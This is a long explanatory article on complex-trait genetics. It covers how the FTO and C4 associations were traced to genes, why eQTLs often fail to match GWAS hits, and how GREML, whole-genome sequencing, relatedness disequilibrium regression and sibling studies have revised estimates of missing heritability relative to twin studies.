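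The team therefore used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change that single letter in living cells. Changing T to C in cells from a person without the risk version doubled the activity of IRX3 and IRX5, and changing it back undid the increase. Changing C to T in a risk carrier's cells raised their heat production sevenfold. Claussnitzer and colleagues concluded that the risk allele makes precursor cells develop into white fat cells, which store energy, rather than beige ones, which burn it as heat.

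Editing one letter of DNA gives very direct evidence that the variant affects these genes, but weaker evidence about why people gain weight, because the cells were in a dish. People with the risk version also tend to eat more, which a change in fat cells does not obviously explain.

Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues (2021), a team that included Claussnitzer, studied both fat and brain in *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5*. They put short pieces of DNA containing each of 87 common variants next to a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to measure, and tested them in mouse cells. After a second round of tests, they found that four variants changed enhancer activity in fat-cell precursors and that two of these also did so in nerve cells. People usually inherit the four risk alleles together, and all four raise activity, so there may be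 no single causal variant to find.

Sobreira and colleagues also deleted the corresponding 20,000 letters in mice. This lowered the activity of both IRX genes in fat-cell precursors and in the embryonic hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control appetite, but not in mature fat cells or the adult hypothalamus. Mice without IRX3 had a weaker preference for sugar. In a survey of 118,950 people, variants in the FTO region had the second-strongest association in the genome with preferring sweet food to salty. The deletion also lowered the activity of another nearby gene, RPGRIP1L, in the hypothalamus, so that gene may contribute too.

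Other experiments support parts of the fat-cell account. *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* reports that deleting a conserved stretch around the SNP lowers the activity of both IRX genes in mice. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* finds that human fat cells with the risk alleles are less able to produce heat.

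But researchers got contradictory results when they put the human risk allele into mice. In 2023 one team found that mice with the allele produced *more* heat in brown fat and resisted weight gain, and that the allele acted by raising the activity of FTO itself. Sullivan, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Mice Harboring the Obesity-Associated SNP rs1420185 Exhibit Increased Body Weight*, gave their mice a high-fat diet and kept them warm enough that they did not need to burn energy to maintain their temperature. Mice with the risk allele ate more, used less energy and gained more weight. They also had more IRX3 activity in the brain, and raising IRX3 activity in one part of the hypothalamus was enough to increase eating and weight. Housing temperature may explain some of the disagreement, since the effects in the 2023 mice shrank in warm conditions.

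The evidence that IRX3 is involved is now strong. But 18 years after the association was found, researchers still don't know how much of the effect comes from the brain and how much from fat, or whether FTO and RPGRIP1L contribute.

### C4 and schizophrenia

Geneticists have had more success with the strongest common association with schizophrenia, which lies in the immune-gene region of chromosome 6. The signal spans hundreds of genes, and no known SNP would produce its pattern. Sekar, Bialas and colleagues (2016), in *Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4*, suspected a kind of variation that SNP chips do not read directly. Some of the strongest signals were near the genes for C4, which is part of the complement system, as is the macular degeneration protein CFH.

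C4 comes in two types, C4A and C4B, and a chromosome usually carries one to three C4 genes in a row. Each gene can be long or short, depending on whether it contains a piece of ancient viral DNA that leaves the protein unchanged. Sekar and colleagues worked out how these genes were arranged on 222 chromosomes and found that four arrangements accounted for 90 percent of the chromosomes. In brain tissue from donors, people with more copies of C4A made more C4A RNA (the working copy of the gene), and the viral DNA raised C4A activity relative to C4B.

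The team then used SNPs to infer which arrangements 28,799 people with schizophrenia and 35,986 people without it had. The more C4A an arrangement produced, the higher the risk of schizophrenia. An arrangement's risk was also similar whatever SNPs surrounded it, which would be hard to explain if another nearby variant were responsible. Brain tissue from 35 patients contained 1.4 times as much C4A RNA as tissue from 70 other people, although illness or medication could have contributed to the difference.

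Sekar and colleagues studied the mechanism in mice. Young brains form more synapses (connections between nerve cells) than they keep, and mice without C4 eliminated fewer synapses in the visual system. Too much C4A might therefore make the brain eliminate too many synapses, which would fit the thinner cortex and reduced synapse counts seen in people with schizophrenia.

The evidence that C4 is the gene involved is stronger than the evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which immune cells called microglia remove synapses that complement proteins have marked. Later work found that mice without C4 have a normal number of synapses in the cortex, though extra C4A reduces the number. Yet *Schizophrenia-associated complement C4 impairs synaptic connectivity and decreases microglia-synapse interactions* (2026) reports that microglia interact with synapses less than usual in mice with too much C4.

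C4 also explains very little of the variation in who develops schizophrenia. The riskiest of its four common arrangements carries 1.27 times the risk of the safest, so if people with the safest had a 1 percent risk, people with the riskiest would have a risk of about 1.3 percent. C4 is also one of three independent signals within its own region. *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence* reports more than 250 loci for the disease.

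### The mismatch with gene activity

Explaining the FTO and C4 loci took a large team and many experiments each. Geneticists had hoped for a shortcut that would work on thousands of loci at once. They measure the activity of every gene in tissue samples from hundreds of people and look for variants associated with how active each gene is. These variants are called expression quantitative trait loci, or eQTLs. If a GWAS variant is also an eQTL for some gene, that gene is the obvious candidate.

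The difficulty in testing this method is that nobody knows the right answer at most loci. Connally and colleagues got around it by starting from genes with independent evidence. They took seven traits, including height, type 2 diabetes and LDL cholesterol, and listed genes in which damaging coding variants cause an extreme form of the trait or change the trait itself. Some of these genes came from burden tests, which check whether rare variants that disable a gene, taken together, change a trait. The team statistically removed the influence of coding variants from the GWAS results and then checked whether eQTLs led back to the listed genes:

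| Test | Gene–trait pairs |
|---|---|
| On the list | 220 |
| Within a million letters of a GWAS locus for the trait | 147 |
| Of these, with an eQTL in a relevant tissue | 134 |
| Of the 147, with evidence that the same variants lie behind the eQTL and the GWAS signal | 18 |

About 43 of the pairs would have been near a GWAS locus by chance alone. Even with that many excluded, the method connected only about a sixth of the remaining genes to their loci, and Connally and colleagues say that this result, 18 genes, is not obviously better than chance. Using data from other tissues added only four genes.

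The fine-mapped variants suggest that regulation is still the likely explanation. Of the 37 genes with a high-confidence variant nearby, 25 had one in DNA with signs of regulatory activity in a relevant tissue, but only five of those 25 had a matching effect on gene activity. LDLR, a gene for a cholesterol receptor, typically illustrates the problem, because it has both a GWAS signal for LDL cholesterol and an eQTL, but the two do not match. Connally and colleagues call the gap "missing regulation" and suspect that many variants act only in particular cells, at particular stages or under particular conditions. The FTO variant, whose effect cannot be detected in whole fat tissue, is an example.

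Another explanation is that GWAS and eQTL studies tend to find different genes (Mostafavi, Spence and colleagues, 2023). eQTLs cluster near the starts of genes, unlike GWAS hits. Genes near GWAS hits tend to have known functions, complex regulation and few damaging variants in the population, which suggests that natural selection removes such variants. Genes near eQTLs tend to have the opposite features. Selection keeps variants that strongly change the activity of important genes rare, so eQTL studies mostly find variants that affect genes whose activity matters less.

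Suppose that changing an important gene's activity by one standard deviation moves a trait by 0.2 standard deviations. A common variant that changes the activity by 0.1 standard deviations then moves the trait by 0.02. By the earlier formula, a GWAS of 200,000 people can detect this effect on the trait, and studies of that size exist. Detecting the variant's effect on gene activity would take thousands of tissue samples, but GTEx, the collection that Connally and colleagues used, has fewer than 1,000 donors. Larger eQTL studies should close some of the gap, but they will not help where researchers have sampled the wrong cells or the wrong stage of development.

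### Recent progress

Newer work relies more on combining evidence from common and rare variants. If common noncoding variants near a gene shift a trait slightly, and rare variants that damage the gene's protein shift it a lot, the gene is probably the one responsible. In 2025 geneticists applied this reasoning to 249 measurements of fats and other small molecules in the blood of about 450,000 people. They found associations in 753 regions and could assign a gene at more than 100 loci. Blood chemistry is a favorable case because many of the genes encode enzymes or carriers for the molecules being measured. The approach also needs enough people with damaging variants in each gene, and these variants are rarest in some of the most important genes because selection removes them. For such genes, researchers increasingly switch off enhancers or turn down genes one at a time in cells and measure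 what changes.

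## Where was the missing heritability found?

By 2008, GWAS of tens of thousands of people had linked about 40 loci to height. Together these explained about 5 percent of its variance, although family and twin studies had put its heritability at about 80 percent. Maher (2008), in *Personal genomes*, a news feature for *Nature*, listed six places where the rest might be. Maher also put the gap in centimeters. If the tallest 5 percent of people are 29 centimeters taller than the shortest 5 percent, inheritance should account for about 27 of the 29, but the known variants accounted for only 6. (Variance is in squared units, so 5 percent of the variance corresponds to 22 percent of the distance.)

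Height was not unusual. Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009), in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*, compiled figures for several traits. The studies behind them measured heritability in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable:

| Trait | Loci found by 2009 | Heritability explained |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 5 | 50% |
| Crohn's disease | 32 | 20% |
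| Type 2 diabetes | 18 | 6% |
| Height | 40 | 5% |
| Early heart attack | 9 | 2.8% |

Manolio and colleagues reviewed the explanations proposed at the time. There might be many undiscovered common variants with effects too small for existing studies to detect, or rarer variants with larger effects, which SNP chips mostly missed. For type 2 diabetes, they calculated that just 20 variants would account for most of the clustering in families if each had a frequency of 1 percent and tripled the odds of the disease. Chips were also poor at detecting structural variants, which are changes to longer stretches of DNA, such as deletions, duplications and inversions. A few rare structural variants were already known to have drastic effects, such as a deletion on chromosome 22 that multiplies the odds of schizophrenia by about 40.

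Other explanations implied that less heritability was missing than it seemed. Relatives share homes and habits as well as DNA, and the effects of some genes may depend on other genes. Either could make relatives more alike than additive genetic effects alone would, and so inflate heritability estimates from family studies.

Each explanation called for different research. Geneticists needed larger GWAS if common variants with tiny effects were responsible. But if rare variants were, larger GWAS with the same chips would waste money, and geneticists should sequence whole genomes instead.

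### Estimating heritability from unrelated people

Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, tested the first explanation without having to find new variants. They estimated what share of the variance in height all the SNPs on a chip explain together, including SNPs that don't individually pass the significance threshold. This share is called the SNP heritability. Their method is now called GREML (genomic-relatedness-matrix restricted maximum likelihood).

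The method applies the reasoning of a family study to strangers. Any two people have distant ancestors in common, and by chance some pairs of strangers have slightly more similar DNA than others. If common SNPs affect height, the pairs with more similar SNPs should also be slightly more similar in height.

The first step is to calculate the genetic similarity of every pair. For persons *j* and *k* it is

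A_jk = (1/m) × Σ (x_ij − 2p_i)(x_ik − 2p_i) / 2p_i(1 − p_i)

where *m* is the number of SNPs, x_ij is the number of copies of an allele that person *j* has at SNP *i*, and p_i is the frequency of that allele. The sum runs over all the SNPs. An average person has 2*p* copies, so each bracket says how far someone is from the average. At a SNP with a frequency of 0.5, two people who both have two copies score 1 × 1 / 0.5 = 2. If one has two copies and the other has none, they score −2. Sharing a rare allele counts for much more: two people who each have one copy of an allele with a frequency of 1 percent score about 49.

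Averaged over the genome, full siblings have a genetic similarity of about 0.5 and first cousins about 0.125. Yang and colleagues started with 4,259 people who were not known to be related and removed one person from every pair with a similarity above 0.025, which left 3,925 people. Similarity between the remaining pairs was typically within about 0.005 of zero.

The second step is to compare these similarities with the trait. If V_SNP is the variance due to the SNPs, then the average squared difference in height between two people is

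2V_P − 2V_SNP × A_jk

The expected squared difference in height between two people falls in a straight line as their genetic similarity rises. With height in standard deviations, Yang and colleagues got an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01. Halving the intercept gives a total variance of 0.99, and halving the size of the slope gives a SNP variance of about 0.505, so the SNPs explain 51 percent of the variance. The expected squared difference is 1.96 for a pair with a similarity of 0.02, compared with 1.98 for a pair with a similarity of zero. This drop is so small that it is detectable only because 3,925 people make 7.7 million pairs.

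The regression was a check on the main analysis, which used restricted maximum likelihood. This method uses the whole matrix of similarities to find the split between SNP variance and all other variance that makes the observed heights most probable. It estimated that the 294,831 SNPs explained 45 percent of the variance in height, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 61 percent, but even the bottom of that range is far above 5 percent.

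A sample of 3,925 people is too small to estimate 294,831 separate SNP effects. GREML instead treats the effects as random draws from a bell curve and estimates only the curve's width. This gives the SNPs' total contribution but doesn't identify which ones contribute. The estimate also depends very little on how many SNPs are causal. When Yang and colleagues simulated traits with a heritability of 0.5, GREML returned 0.513 with 2,000 causal SNPs and 0.510 with 3,000.

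### Why strangers, and what could go wrong

Using strangers avoids the main weaknesses of family studies. *Concepts, estimation and interpretation of SNP-based heritability*, a later guide to the method by Yang, Zeng and colleagues, points out that two strangers who share slightly more DNA than average are unlikely to share more of their environment too, at least in a fairly homogeneous population. Effects that depend on combinations of genes also hardly matter, because the resemblance they cause between two people is roughly proportional to the square of their genetic similarity. For a pair with a similarity of 0.01, the similarity for these effects would be only about 0.0001.

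The estimate could be wrong if some of the supposed strangers were distant cousins or came from the same region, because they might then resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the SNPs. In that case, a pair with similar DNA on one chromosome should also tend to have similar DNA on the others. Yang and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. Correcting for ancestry with principal components, the usual method, made little difference to the estimate.

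*Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data*, a study of 14,419 African-American adults, produced almost the same estimate for height, 44.7 percent. It also raises the concern that low levels of hidden relatedness could bias estimates of this kind. The concern is fair, because the estimates depend on such small differences in genetic similarity. For height, the later discovery of thousands of individual SNPs has largely resolved this concern.

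### Hidden and still missing

Known variants explained 5 percentage points of the 80 percent heritability. Common SNPs whose individual effects were too small to detect explained another 40 points, which geneticists call "hiding" heritability. They call the unexplained 35 points "still-missing" heritability.

Hidden heritability should be found as samples grow, and for height it was. In 2022, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* accounted for nearly all of the heritability due to common SNPs. The map came twelve years after the estimate that this heritability existed, and it required more than a thousand times as many people. Other traits seemed similar. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2013) reported in *Ubiquitous Polygenicity of Human Complex Traits* that earlier studies of Europeans had shown that common SNPs capture 30 to 50 percent of the heritability of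 traits such as height, body mass index (BMI), schizophrenia and rheumatoid arthritis.

A larger GWAS with the same chips could not recover the still-missing part. Yang and colleagues suspected that much of it came from causal variants that the chip's SNPs represent poorly. To measure the problem, they divided the SNPs at random into two sets, pretended that one set was causal, and checked how well similarity at the other set predicted similarity at the "causal" one. Correcting for the shortfall raised their estimate from 45 to 54 percent. (The regression above already includes this correction.)

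They then repeated the exercise with "causal" SNPs whose rarer allele had a frequency below 10 percent. Such SNPs are less correlated with the others on the chip, so the correction is larger, and the estimate rose to 84 percent. The standard error was 16 percentage points, so the result showed only that less common variants could account for the missing heritability. Geneticists had to sequence those variants directly to find out whether they did.

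### Whole genomes

Sequencing reads every letter of a person's DNA that the technology can reach, including rare variants that no chip was designed to detect. But GREML needs data from many people, especially when there are many variants. In studies of about 25,000 sequenced people, the heritability estimate for height was 68 percent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise to tell whether any heritability was still missing.

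*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; published online in November 2025) used 347,630 genomes from UK Biobank, a collection of DNA and health data from about half a million British volunteers. The genomes came from people of European ancestry who were not closely related. The team analyzed 40 million variants with frequencies as low as 0.01 percent, meaning that about one person in 5,000 carries the allele. They called a variant rare if its frequency was below 1 percent.

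The team sorted the 40 million variants into eight groups, by frequency and by how strongly each variant is correlated with its neighbors. They built a similarity matrix for each group and estimated all eight contributions together, because using a single matrix would have meant assuming that rare and common variants contribute equally to the variance. For comparison, they estimated heritability in the traditional way from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, so that both estimates used the same measurements of each trait.

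On average over 34 traits and diseases, the sequenced variants accounted for 88 percent of the heritability found in relatives. Common variants contributed 68 points and rare ones 20. The table shows how much this varied. In the second and third columns, 1 would mean all of a trait's variance:

| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from sequenced DNA | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
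| White blood cell count | 0.319 | 0.324 | 102% |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.239 | 0.228 | 95% |
| Body mass index | 0.392 | 0.339 | 86% |
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 | 80% |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.541 | 0.398 | 74% |
| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 | 49% |
| Telomere length | 0.377 | 0.127 | 34% |

For 15 of the traits, the two estimates were fairly precise and did not differ significantly, so their heritability may no longer be missing. Height still has a gap of 17 points. The relative gap is largest for the length of telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes.

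The average of 88 percent is slightly high because nine traits, whose DNA estimates are at least as high as the ones from relatives, pull up the average of the ratios. Measured variants can't account for more than all of the additive variance, so any excess must be error in one estimate or the other. Dividing the average DNA estimate (0.284) by the average estimate from relatives (0.335) gives about 85 percent.

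The estimated share due to rare variants may also be too high. The team began with 41 traits and kept the 34 for which both the overall estimate and the contribution of rare variants were statistically detectable, which they acknowledge could inflate the average. The selection also excluded most of the common diseases they looked at, because a database of volunteers has too few patients for a precise estimate. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that the benchmark, estimates from relatives, includes an unknown amount of environmental influence, and the DNA estimates for education and intelligence-test scores fell once the team corrected for where in Britain people were born.

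Most of the heritability that seemed missing in 2008 was in common variants with small effects, and a smaller part was in rare ones.

### Found but not located

Wainschtein and colleagues also ran an ordinary GWAS on the same traits, using 452,618 genomes. At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the usual one, they found 12,129 independent associations, 11,243 with common variants and 886 with rare ones. On average, the common associations explained 31 percent of the heritability due to common variants, and the rare ones explained 11 percent of the heritability due to rare variants. Since common variants contributed 68 points and rare variants 20, the associations together explained less than a quarter of the heritability measured in relatives. The GREML estimate for all the sequenced variants was 88 percent.

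A geneticist can therefore be fairly confident that a trait's heritability is in the measured DNA without knowing where most of it is. Like an estimate from twins, the total does not show how many variants are involved. 300 SNPs that each explain 0.1 percent of the variance would produce the same downward slope as 30,000 that each explain 0.001 percent.

Researchers can narrow down where the heritability lies by applying the method to parts of the genome separately. The evidence that chromosomes contribute in proportion to their length comes from such analyses, including Yang (2011), which used 11,586 people. Wainschtein and colleagues separated coding from noncoding variants. Coding variants made up 0.7 percent of the variants but accounted for about 17 percent of the heritability, so a coding variant contributes far more on average than a noncoding one. But this does not identify which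 coding variants matter, and more than four-fifths of the heritability was in noncoding DNA.

The share of heritability that geneticists have located varies widely by trait. Across the 34 traits, the common associations in this GWAS explained 2 to 56 percent of the heritability due to common variants, and the rare associations explained 0.2 to 50 percent of the heritability due to rare variants. Blood fats are the most favorable case. For LDL cholesterol, 41 rare variants explain about 1 percent of the variance, which is more than a third of what all rare variants contribute. The team found similar results in a separate sample of about 67,000 people.

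The single variant that explained the most variance in a trait was a short deletion in the gene ASGR1, with a frequency of 0.8 percent. It raises the level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme measured in blood tests, by 1.43 standard deviations and explains about 3 percent of the variance in that level. No comparable effect was found for behavioral traits such as neuroticism.

Manolio and colleagues had already warned against making it the goal to explain all of a trait's heritability. They saw the purpose of the research as understanding disease well enough to prevent or treat it, and they thought people would be content to leave some heritability unexplained if one variant led to a cheap and effective treatment. GREML, by contrast, can account for nearly all of a trait's heritability without identifying anything to treat.

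### Rare variants lie near common ones

Rare variants could have pointed to a new set of genes. For height, they mostly haven't. Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, searched 447,461 UK Biobank genomes for variants associated with height, BMI and the ratio of waist to hips, then tested what they found in 225,515 Americans. For height, 75 associations with variants below 1 percent frequency held up in Americans of European ancestry. The team measured how far each was from the nearest of the 12,111 common SNPs on the 2022 map:

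| Distance from a known SNP | Share of the genome this covers | Rare associations within it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35,000 letters | 21% | 64 of 75 (85%) |
| Up to 100,000 letters | 44% | 73 of 75 (97%) |

The paper's abstract reports the 97 percent figure, but the first row is stronger evidence, because only about a fifth of randomly placed variants would fall within 35,000 letters of a known SNP, while nearly half would fall within 100,000. Wainschtein and colleagues also found 97 percent for height, but this is not independent confirmation, because both teams used UK Biobank.

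The overlap helps geneticists combine common and rare variants to identify the gene behind a locus, as they did for blood chemistry in 2025. Rare variants also have fewer correlated neighbors, which makes the causal ones easier to identify. Seven common variants near the gene FGF18 each shift height by less than 3 millimeters. Hawkes and colleagues found that rare variants in a noncoding stretch at the start of the same gene are together associated with height, and some have effects of around 6 centimeters. This makes FGF18 the likely target of the common variants too.

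A rare variant can have a large effect on the people who carry it and still contribute little to heritability. One insertion in a gene that regulates other genes changes height by 3.8 centimeters per copy, but its frequency is 0.014 percent. Using the earlier formula and a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, it explains about 0.008 percent of the variance in height. A common allele that adds 1.4 millimeters explains more than twice as much.

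### How much do rare variants contribute?

Geneticists agree less about the size of the rare-variant contribution than about the common one. Hawkes and colleagues estimated that variants below 1 percent frequency account for 11 percent of the DNA-based heritability of height, and for essentially none of that of BMI or waist-to-hip ratio. Wainschtein and colleagues detected a rare-variant contribution to both BMI and waist-to-hip ratio, using largely the same people but a different statistical method (and, for the ratio, a slightly different measure). *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants* reports that rare coding variants alone explain 21.9 percent of the variance in height. Hawkes and colleagues put the contribution of all rare variants, coding or not, at 8.4 percent of the variance, although their main analysis left out the very rarest. Rare variants probably matter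 less than common ones for most of these traits, but estimates of how much less depend on the method.

The same study of coding variants pooled the rare variants in each gene, much as a burden test does. Pooling lost 79 percent of the heritability that the variants explained when kept separate. Some variants in a gene may raise a trait while others lower it or do nothing, and a pooled count combines them as if their effects were the same.

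The methods become unreliable for the rarest variants. When Hawkes and colleagues extended their analysis of height to alleles with as few as ten copies in the sample, they got a total heritability of 1.005, which is impossible because heritability cannot exceed 1. They attributed the excess to bias, possibly from leftover differences in ancestry, and estimated, by extrapolating from the more reliable data, that ultra-rare variants contribute about 5 percent of the variance. When Wainschtein and colleagues included such variants, they got significantly negative estimates for many traits, which are also impossible. For number of children, including them raised the estimate from 0.074 to 0.126, close to the 0.15 found in relatives. That could explain most of the gap for this trait, but Wainschtein and colleagues advise caution.

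Structural variants, which are changes to longer stretches of DNA, may account for part of the remaining missing heritability. The sequencing in UK Biobank reads DNA in short pieces, so it often misses them. *Structural variants contribute substantially to complex trait heritability* (2026) reports that each person has about 20,000 structural variants of at least 50 letters, compared with millions of SNPs, but that the two kinds affect a similar number of letters in total. The reference genome that Wainschtein and colleagues used also lacks about 8 percent of human DNA, much of it highly repetitive. They tested common variants in a more complete reference and found that the additional variants would raise the heritability due to common variants by about 5 percent, less than their number would suggest.

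## How much of the missing heritability was never genetic?

How much heritability is missing depends on which estimate of the total is right. Wainschtein and colleagues used relatives in UK Biobank to estimate heritability, which averaged 34 percent of the variance across traits, and sequenced DNA accounts for 88 percent of that heritability. Twin studies of similar traits typically give estimates of 50 to 60 percent. If the twin estimates are right, a lot of heritability is still missing, but if they are too high, some of the heritability that geneticists spent 15 years looking for never existed.

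### The twin method

Identical twins have essentially the same DNA, while fraternal twins are genetically no more alike than other siblings, with a similarity of about 0.5. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. In the simplest model, twins resemble each other because of additive genetic effects (h²) and because of their shared environment (c²). If r_MZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins in some trait, and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins, then

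r_MZ = h² + c²

r_DZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting one from the other removes c² and leaves half of h², so

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

*Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* (2020) pooled data on 193,518 twins from 16 countries and estimated heritability (h²) at 0.43 and the effect of shared environment (c²) at 0.31. In this model, those figures imply correlations of 0.74 for identical twins and 0.525 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between the correlations, 0.215, gives the h² of 0.43. The remaining 0.26 of the variance comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

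The formula works only if c² is the same for both kinds of twins (the equal-environments assumption). But parents may treat identical twins more alike, and the twins may choose the same friends or copy each other more. The formula doubles any extra similarity this causes and counts it as genetic. If the correlation between identical twins rises by 0.05 for these reasons, the heritability estimate will be 0.10 too high. A rise of 0.15 would make a heritability of 0.3 look like 0.6. Dressing twins alike probably wouldn't have that large an effect, but twins deciding together whether to stay in school might.

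### Phantom heritability

The formula also assumes that genetic effects add up. Suppose that combinations of variants at two loci account for 10 percent of the variance. Identical twins share every such combination, but fraternal twins share only about a quarter (half at one locus times half at the other). The interaction therefore adds 10 points to the identical twins' correlation and 2.5 to the fraternal twins'. The formula doubles this difference, so it overestimates additive heritability by 15 points.

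Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012), in *The mystery of missing heritability*, called this excess "phantom heritability" because no newly discovered variant could account for it. To show how large it could be, they used a model in which a trait depends on whichever of several inputs is lowest, as a chemical reaction depends on its scarcest ingredient. A variant that raises one input has no effect in a person whose lowest input is a different one. Their example has four inputs, and half the variance of each is genetic. The trait's correlation is 62.4 percent between identical twins and 35.4 percent between fraternal twins, so the formula gives a heritability of 54 percent, but the true narrow-sense heritability is 25.4 percent. A geneticist who had found every variant would therefore think that more than half of the heritability was still missing.

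Zuk and colleagues applied the model to Crohn's disease. The 71 loci known at the time would explain 21.5 percent of its heritability if their effects add up, but 57.5 percent if the disease depends on the lowest of three inputs. The available data could not distinguish between these possibilities, because interactions are very hard to detect. If two variants each have a frequency of 20 percent and raise the risk of a disease 1.3-fold, they calculated, detecting either variant takes about 4,900 people, but detecting the interaction between them takes about 450,000. Geneticists' failure to find many interactions was therefore only weak evidence that few existed.

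Zuk and colleagues claimed only that nobody had ruled out interactions as the explanation for most of the missing heritability. The evidence since then has mostly gone against large interactions. Interactions alone would make the correlation between fraternal twins less than half of that between identical twins. In the example above it is more than half only because the siblings also share much of their environment, so the model needs both interactions and shared environment to resemble ordinary twin data. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* compared heritability estimates from six classes of relatives for type 2 diabetes, coronary artery disease and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The estimates differed between classes as one would expect from shared environment, but not from interactions alone. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*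 reports that a purely additive model generally fit the resemblance between relatives in UK Biobank very well.

### Associations that are not direct effects

Estimates from DNA can also be too high, because a variant can be associated with a trait without affecting the person who carries it.

Population stratification, or differences in ancestry within a sample, can lead a GWAS to link variants to traits they don't affect. Researchers use principal components to correct for ancestry, but these can miss finer differences. In Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of English families with Norman surnames, who still do better than others in admissions to Oxford and Cambridge more than 900 years after the Norman conquest. A GWAS could therefore link any variant that is more common in those families to education.

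Assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners who resemble them, can also inflate estimates of heritability. If educated people marry each other, their children inherit variants that favor education from both parents, and these variants come to occur together even when they are on different chromosomes. The effect a GWAS estimates for each variant then includes part of the effect of the others. Using one simple regression method, Wainschtein and colleagues estimated heritability at 86 percent for height and 46 percent for education. Correcting for assortative mating lowered these estimates to 70 and 35 percent.

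Parents' variants can also affect their children indirectly, which geneticists call genetic nurture. Suppose a variant makes parents read more to their children, and the reading helps the children at school. Children often inherit the variant from the parent who read to them, so it will be associated with doing well at school. But editing it into a child would not help that child, because the benefit comes from the child's environment. Even modest indirect effects can inflate heritability estimates. If each variant's indirect effect is a third of its direct effect, its association with the trait is 4/3 as strong as the direct effect alone would make it. The variance it seems to explain depends on the square of that, or 16/9, so a true heritability of 20 percent would be estimated at about 36 percent.

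Geneticists can measure the combined size of these problems by checking how well a polygenic score predicts differences between siblings, who have the same parents and ancestry. Alexander's review describes a score for education that explains 14 percent of the variance in the population, of which only about 4 points reflect direct effects. That corresponds to an effect about half as strong within families as between them. The loss seems to be much smaller for cognitive ability. Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) presents a study of 5,378 pairs of siblings in which the effect within families was about 88 percent as strong as the effect between them. Family background may matter more for how long people stay in school than for how they score on tests.

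### Estimating heritability within families

The same reasoning can give an estimate of total heritability. Each parent has two copies of every stretch of DNA and passes on one of them at random, as if by tossing a coin. As a result, some pairs of siblings share more than half of their DNA and others share less. The standard deviation is about 4 percentage points, according to *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating*, so nearly all pairs share between 42 and 58 percent. Sibling regression tests whether the pairs that share more are also more alike. *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* gives the equation:

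r = c² + (share of DNA in common) × h²

If heritability is 0.5, the correlation should be 0.08 higher among siblings who share 58 percent of their DNA than among those who share 42 percent. Upbringing can't easily produce this difference, because chance determines how much DNA siblings share, regardless of the home they grew up in. But measuring such a small difference precisely requires a very large number of siblings. The method also assumes that siblings do not affect each other's traits, and its estimates include some of the variance from gene interactions.

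In 2018 geneticists in Iceland introduced relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR), a method with fewer of these weaknesses. It can use any two people, as long as their parents' DNA is also available. The researchers calculate how closely the two people should be related on average, based on how closely one person's parents are related to the other's. The pair's actual relatedness is slightly higher or lower, depending on which copies of their parents' genes each happened to inherit. RDR estimates heritability from these random deviations, so differences in region, ancestry or upbringing hardly affect the estimate. In a test on a simulated trait with a true heritability of 40 percent, in which parents' variants also affected their children, an ordinary comparison of relatives gave an estimate of 93 percent and RDR gave 39 percent.

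They then estimated the heritability of 14 real traits using 54,888 Icelanders. There were too few identical twins in Iceland for a precise twin estimate, so they compared their results with twin studies from Scandinavia, mostly Sweden. Six of the traits show the pattern, with standard errors in brackets:

| Trait | RDR, Iceland | Sibling regression, Iceland | Twin studies, Scandinavia |
|---|---|---|---|
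| Height | 55% (4) | 68% (10) | 81% |
| HDL cholesterol | 45% (5) | 51% (11) | 69% |
| Total cholesterol | 31% (5) | 15% (13) | 57% |
| Body mass index | 29% (6) | 39% (12) | 65% |
| Creatinine | 23% (4) | 4% (11) | 59% |
| Education | 17% (9) | 40% (15) | 43% |

Twin estimates were available for nine traits. All nine were significantly higher than the RDR estimates, by 33 points on average. Some of the gap could be a real difference between Iceland and Sweden.

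A much larger sibling study followed in 2025. *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* estimated heritability at 18 percent for alcohol consumption, 34 percent for ever having smoked, 34 percent for asthma and 43 percent for type 2 diabetes, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points.

### Three averages near 30 percent

The geneticist Sasha Gusev, who wrote *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, put these results side by side with those of Wainschtein and colleagues:

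| Method | Population | Traits | Average heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDR | Iceland | 14 | about 30% |
| Sibling regression | 23andMe customers | 14 | about 30% |
| Sequenced DNA of unrelated people | UK Biobank | 34 | about 30% |
| Twin studies of these traits | various | – | 50–60% |

Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold. He argues that undiscovered rare variants can't explain the higher twin estimates, because sibling regression already includes the effects of nearly all inherited variants, however rare. He argues that interactions can't explain them either, because sibling regression, which picks up interactions, gives the same average heritability as RDR, which doesn't.

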